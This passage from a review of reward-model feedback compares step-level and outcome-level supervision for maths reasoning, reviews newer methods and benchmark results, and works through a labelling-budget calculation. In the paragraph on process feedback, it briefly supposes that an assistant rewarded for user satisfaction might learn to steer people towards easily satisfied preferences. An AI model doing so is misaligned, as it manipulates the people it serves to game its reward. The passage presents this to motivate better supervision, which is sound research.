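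Liu and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer method could benefit from unequal segments. They also assume that a rater can judge half of a junction crossing as well as a whole one. If cutting a drive at natural boundaries makes the segments easier to judge, it may well be worth some loss of efficiency.

### Process and outcome supervision

The results of two experiments on mathematics seemed at first to conflict about whether step labels are worth collecting. Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a language model on grade-school problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind right ones. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

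| Training of the system | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

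Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. The choice of reward model mattered far less. The small difference in faulty reasoning between the last two rows is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The outcome model's rate is 0.6% if we count only faults that both annotators found, and 8.3% if we count faults that either found.

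The outcome reward model did well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels, but only 77% of the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because faulty steps may lead to good outcomes more often in other domains.

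The experiment tested what a few step labels add to many outcome labels, rather than comparing the two kinds of label separately. The outcome model learned from about 680,000 automatically graded solutions. The step model started as a copy of the outcome model and then trained on 1,560 solutions with human step labels. On easy problems, the step labels added little.

Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and about 48 times as many labelled solutions. Their step reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than the outcome model or a majority vote. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

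The outcome model was trained on at least ten times as many solutions as the step model, and its solutions were drawn at random, while the step model's were mostly wrong but convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large step model, instead of humans, labelled solutions to train much smaller models. The small models were trained on the same solutions and differed only in the kind of label. Step labels produced the best reward models at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Outcome labels from the large model came second, ahead of automatic answer checks, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

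This is the cleanest evidence that step labels contain more useful information, but it doesn't show how reliably people produce them. The labels came from a large model, so they had no errors caused by boredom or misclicks. They may also have been unusually easy for a smaller model of similar design to learn.

Finer feedback should help most on hard problems, where outcome labels provide little information because most solutions are wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, an outcome label provides at most 0.47 bits on average. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of 14 steps, identifying that step adds about 3.4 bits on average.

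Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of the amount of supervision. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, consistent with the earlier result, but step labels did better as their number grew. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and problems of different difficulty, and nobody varied these one at a time.

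When a program can check the answer, outcome labels are almost free and step labels are expensive. Otherwise, the two cost about the same. Choosing which solutions to label saves money. In one small-scale experiment, labelling mainly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. For a student, for example, the final answer is an incomplete measure because the reasoning must also be sound. An assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Ratings of its individual actions would not reward it for the later change in people's preferences.

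### Step labels without people

Later work made the choice less simple, because models can now produce step labels or infer them from outcomes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, compared reward models built on versions of the same seven-billion-parameter language model. The scores come from ProcessBench, the test of finding first mistakes described earlier:

| Training labels | Grade-school problems | OlympiadBench | Average of four sets |
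|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Outcome labels, with the FreePRM method | 74.2 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| Automatic step labels from sampled completions | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 |

Noisy step labels did much worse than outcome labels, although they were nominally finer. Human step labels did clearly better on the olympiad problems but not on the easy ones. The human labels were also for a different set of solutions, so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

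FreePRM first labels every step with the solution's outcome, so even the sound steps of a wrong solution are labelled incorrect. The reward model can then split its prediction among "right", "wrong" and "unsure". For a step labelled incorrect, the loss is low as long as "wrong" and "unsure" together get nearly all the probability, so the model can rate a sound step "unsure" instead of "wrong". To keep the model from rating every step "unsure", training randomly ignores that option and gives the last step extra weight. These two additions raised the average score from 28.5 to 49.1 with a fifth of the data.

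The results were erratic, though. The average score fell to 41.7 when the data doubled to two-fifths of the full set, then rose to 53.0 with all of it, so the method probably needs careful tuning.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use the idea that one bad step makes a whole solution wrong. Their reward model estimates the probability $p_t$ that a mistake has occurred by step $t$. It then combines the estimates into one prediction for the solution, giving more weight to the higher ones:

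$$\hat p = \frac{p_1 e^{p_1/\alpha} + \dots + p_T e^{p_T/\alpha}}{e^{p_1/\alpha} + \dots + e^{p_T/\alpha}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the highest estimates dominate. If four steps have estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.89, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. Training compares the combined prediction with the outcome label. Using the highest estimate alone failed because the model learned to produce useful estimates only at the last step.

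Using the same training solutions and base model as FreePRM, Jia and colleagues' method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a model trained on automatic step labels averaged 27.8. They acknowledge that their method still trails models trained on human step labels. It also trails FreePRM's reported 53.0, even though both methods learn only from outcomes, so the training method can matter as much as label granularity.

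A reward model can also be much better at finding mistakes but only slightly better at choosing good answers. The new method beat the model trained on automatic step labels by more than 12 points on ProcessBench, which tests finding mistakes, but by only 1.4 points when the models had to pick one solution from 8, 32 or 64. On that second task, the new method was right 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% for the model trained on automatic step labels and 50.2% for a majority vote.

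Jia and colleagues ran a more controlled test with human labels from PRM800K. They reduced each solution's step labels to a single verdict on whether the solution contained a mistake. With the best setting of $\alpha$, a reward model trained on the verdicts nearly matched one trained on all the step labels. They chose that setting by trying several on the benchmark itself, which biases the result upward.

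If the finding holds up, a useful compromise would be to ask labellers only whether a solution contains a mistake and leave the reward model to locate it. In the physics study described earlier, people agreed far more often about whether there was a mistake than about which step it was in. Labellers would still have to check the solution, so this wouldn't save much reading, but it would avoid arguments about step boundaries.

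### Rating more criteria

Feedback can also become finer by covering more qualities of an output. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) tested this on about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged their ratings. One reward model predicted the average directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, then combined them into an overall score.

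The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, even when all the models trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger at an equal budget, because the researchers assumed that labeling each attribute would cost as much as collecting an overall rating.

A model supplied the attribute labels, so the experiment doesn't show that human ratings of attributes are useless. The design of the reward models may also have contributed to the poor result. Every model learned from the same overall ratings, but the attribute models had to predict them from a short list of attributes. If people liked an image for its composition and no attribute covered composition, the attribute models lost that information.

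The direct model's advantage disappeared in a second test. Collins and colleagues used a direct model and a twelve-attribute model to choose images, then asked people which choices they preferred. The direct model's choices got 25.6% of the votes, the attribute model's got 24.9%, and the rest were "unsure".

In the same test, people took 53 seconds on average to make an overall comparison. Comparisons on eight separate attributes took between 13 and 56 seconds each, or 186 seconds for the set. In an hour, one person could make about 68 overall comparisons or complete 19 full sets. Much of the extra effort would have been wasted, because 99% of the time people were unsure which image was funnier, and 83% of the time they were unsure which was more disturbing.

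Collins and colleagues then built an artificial case where they knew which attributes mattered. They used a fixed rule to label each image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes beat one that learned only the good-or-bad labels. Adding five irrelevant attributes made little difference, but using only irrelevant ones made the model much worse. Rating more criteria can therefore help if developers already know what people care about, but they are often collecting feedback to find that out.

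### Noisy feedback and finer scales

Metz and colleagues compared six types of simulated feedback on robot and driving tasks, first without noise and then with increasing amounts of it. Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while models trained on descriptions lost less.

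A description here is a reward for a group of similar moments, such as a robot in roughly the same pose making roughly the same movement. The simulation supplied 10,000 of these, each averaged over the moments in its group. This feedback is very fine in time and gives the reward model a direct value for each kind of moment, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to collect from people. They also scaled the noise separately for each type of feedback, so types with the same noise setting may not be equally difficult for people.

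Their results also show that judging feedback types only by the accuracy of the reward model can lead to the wrong choice. In one task, a robot performed poorly even though its reward model correlated well with the true reward. In another, a simulated humanoid performed almost as well as an expert despite a low correlation. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections.

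A cheaper way to make feedback finer is to add levels to a comparison. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each level a number $z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.8 for "slightly better". If the reward model gives the first answer a probability $P$ of winning, the loss is

$$L = -z\log P - (1-z)\log(1-P)$$

With a $z$ of 0 or 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

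The analysis assumes that labels are right on average. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the labels $z$ must average 0.7, however many levels the scale has. Labels of only 0 and 1 then have a variance of 0.21. If raters use only the two levels nearest 0.7, adding a tie reduces the variance to 0.06, and the five levels in the experiment reduce it to 0.02. One five-level label would then be as precise as about ten binary ones.

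They tested this by having a large reward model label the answers for two smaller ones. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the training dataset, reward models scored between 93% and 94% with every label type, so finer labels mainly helped on unfamiliar material.

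The gain would probably be smaller with human raters. The simulated rater knew the exact share of people who would prefer each answer and only had to round it, whereas a real rater has a vague impression and sometimes misreads the answers. With human labels, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reported a gain of only 1.2 points on the same benchmark from using preference strength. Real raters may also be biased, for example towards saying "slightly better" to avoid a firm choice. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. This would give the label a definite meaning, but people may be poor at guessing what others prefer.

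Keeping ties in the training data seems fairly safe. When 25%, 50% or 75% of the training pairs were ties, accuracy on RewardBench stayed within two points of the result without ties. Reward models trained only on ties learned nothing useful. Yet developers often discard this kind of detail. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 project recorded four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

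### How to spend an hour of labelling

A project can compare two kinds of label by how much error remains after the same amount of work. Suppose a rater has 60 minutes to estimate the quality of one system. A quick label takes one minute and has an error with a standard deviation of 1.0. A careful one takes three minutes and has a standard deviation of 0.5. With independent errors, the variance of the average is

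$$\frac{1.0^2}{60} = 0.0167 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5^2}{20} = 0.0125$$

The careful labels are the better choice, even though there are only a third as many. Halving the standard deviation cuts the variance to a quarter, which justifies spending up to four times as long on each label, so the careful labels would stop being worthwhile at four minutes each. Grana's progress scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, compared with 1.5 for marking events, so by the same rule their error variance would need to be about 42% lower to justify the extra time.

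Now suppose the careful labels share a bias of 0.1, perhaps because the instructions draw attention to small faults. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so its square is added to the variance:

$$0.0125 + 0.1^2 = 0.0225$$

The quick labels are now better. Any shared bias above about 0.065 is enough to reverse the choice.

Which labels are better also depends on the time budget. With 20 minutes, the careful labels still have the lower error despite their bias, at 0.0475 compared with 0.05. The errors are equal at 25 minutes, and with ten hours the careful labels' error is nearly seven times as large. A small project should therefore worry mostly about random error, while a large one should spend more of its effort finding out what its raters consistently get wrong.

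Coarse labels can just as easily be biased. An automatic answer check marks as correct every solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and checking more solutions won't fix that. If step labels catch those faults, step labels become more attractive as the budget grows.

This calculation assumes that both kinds of label estimate the same number, which is reasonable when choosing between a quick rating and a careful one. But it undervalues step labels, which also show where a solution went wrong. And it leaves out the benefit of variety, since a reward model may learn more from quick labels on 60 different answers than from careful labels on 20. To account for both, a project would have to spend the same number of hours labeling in each format, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the resulting systems.
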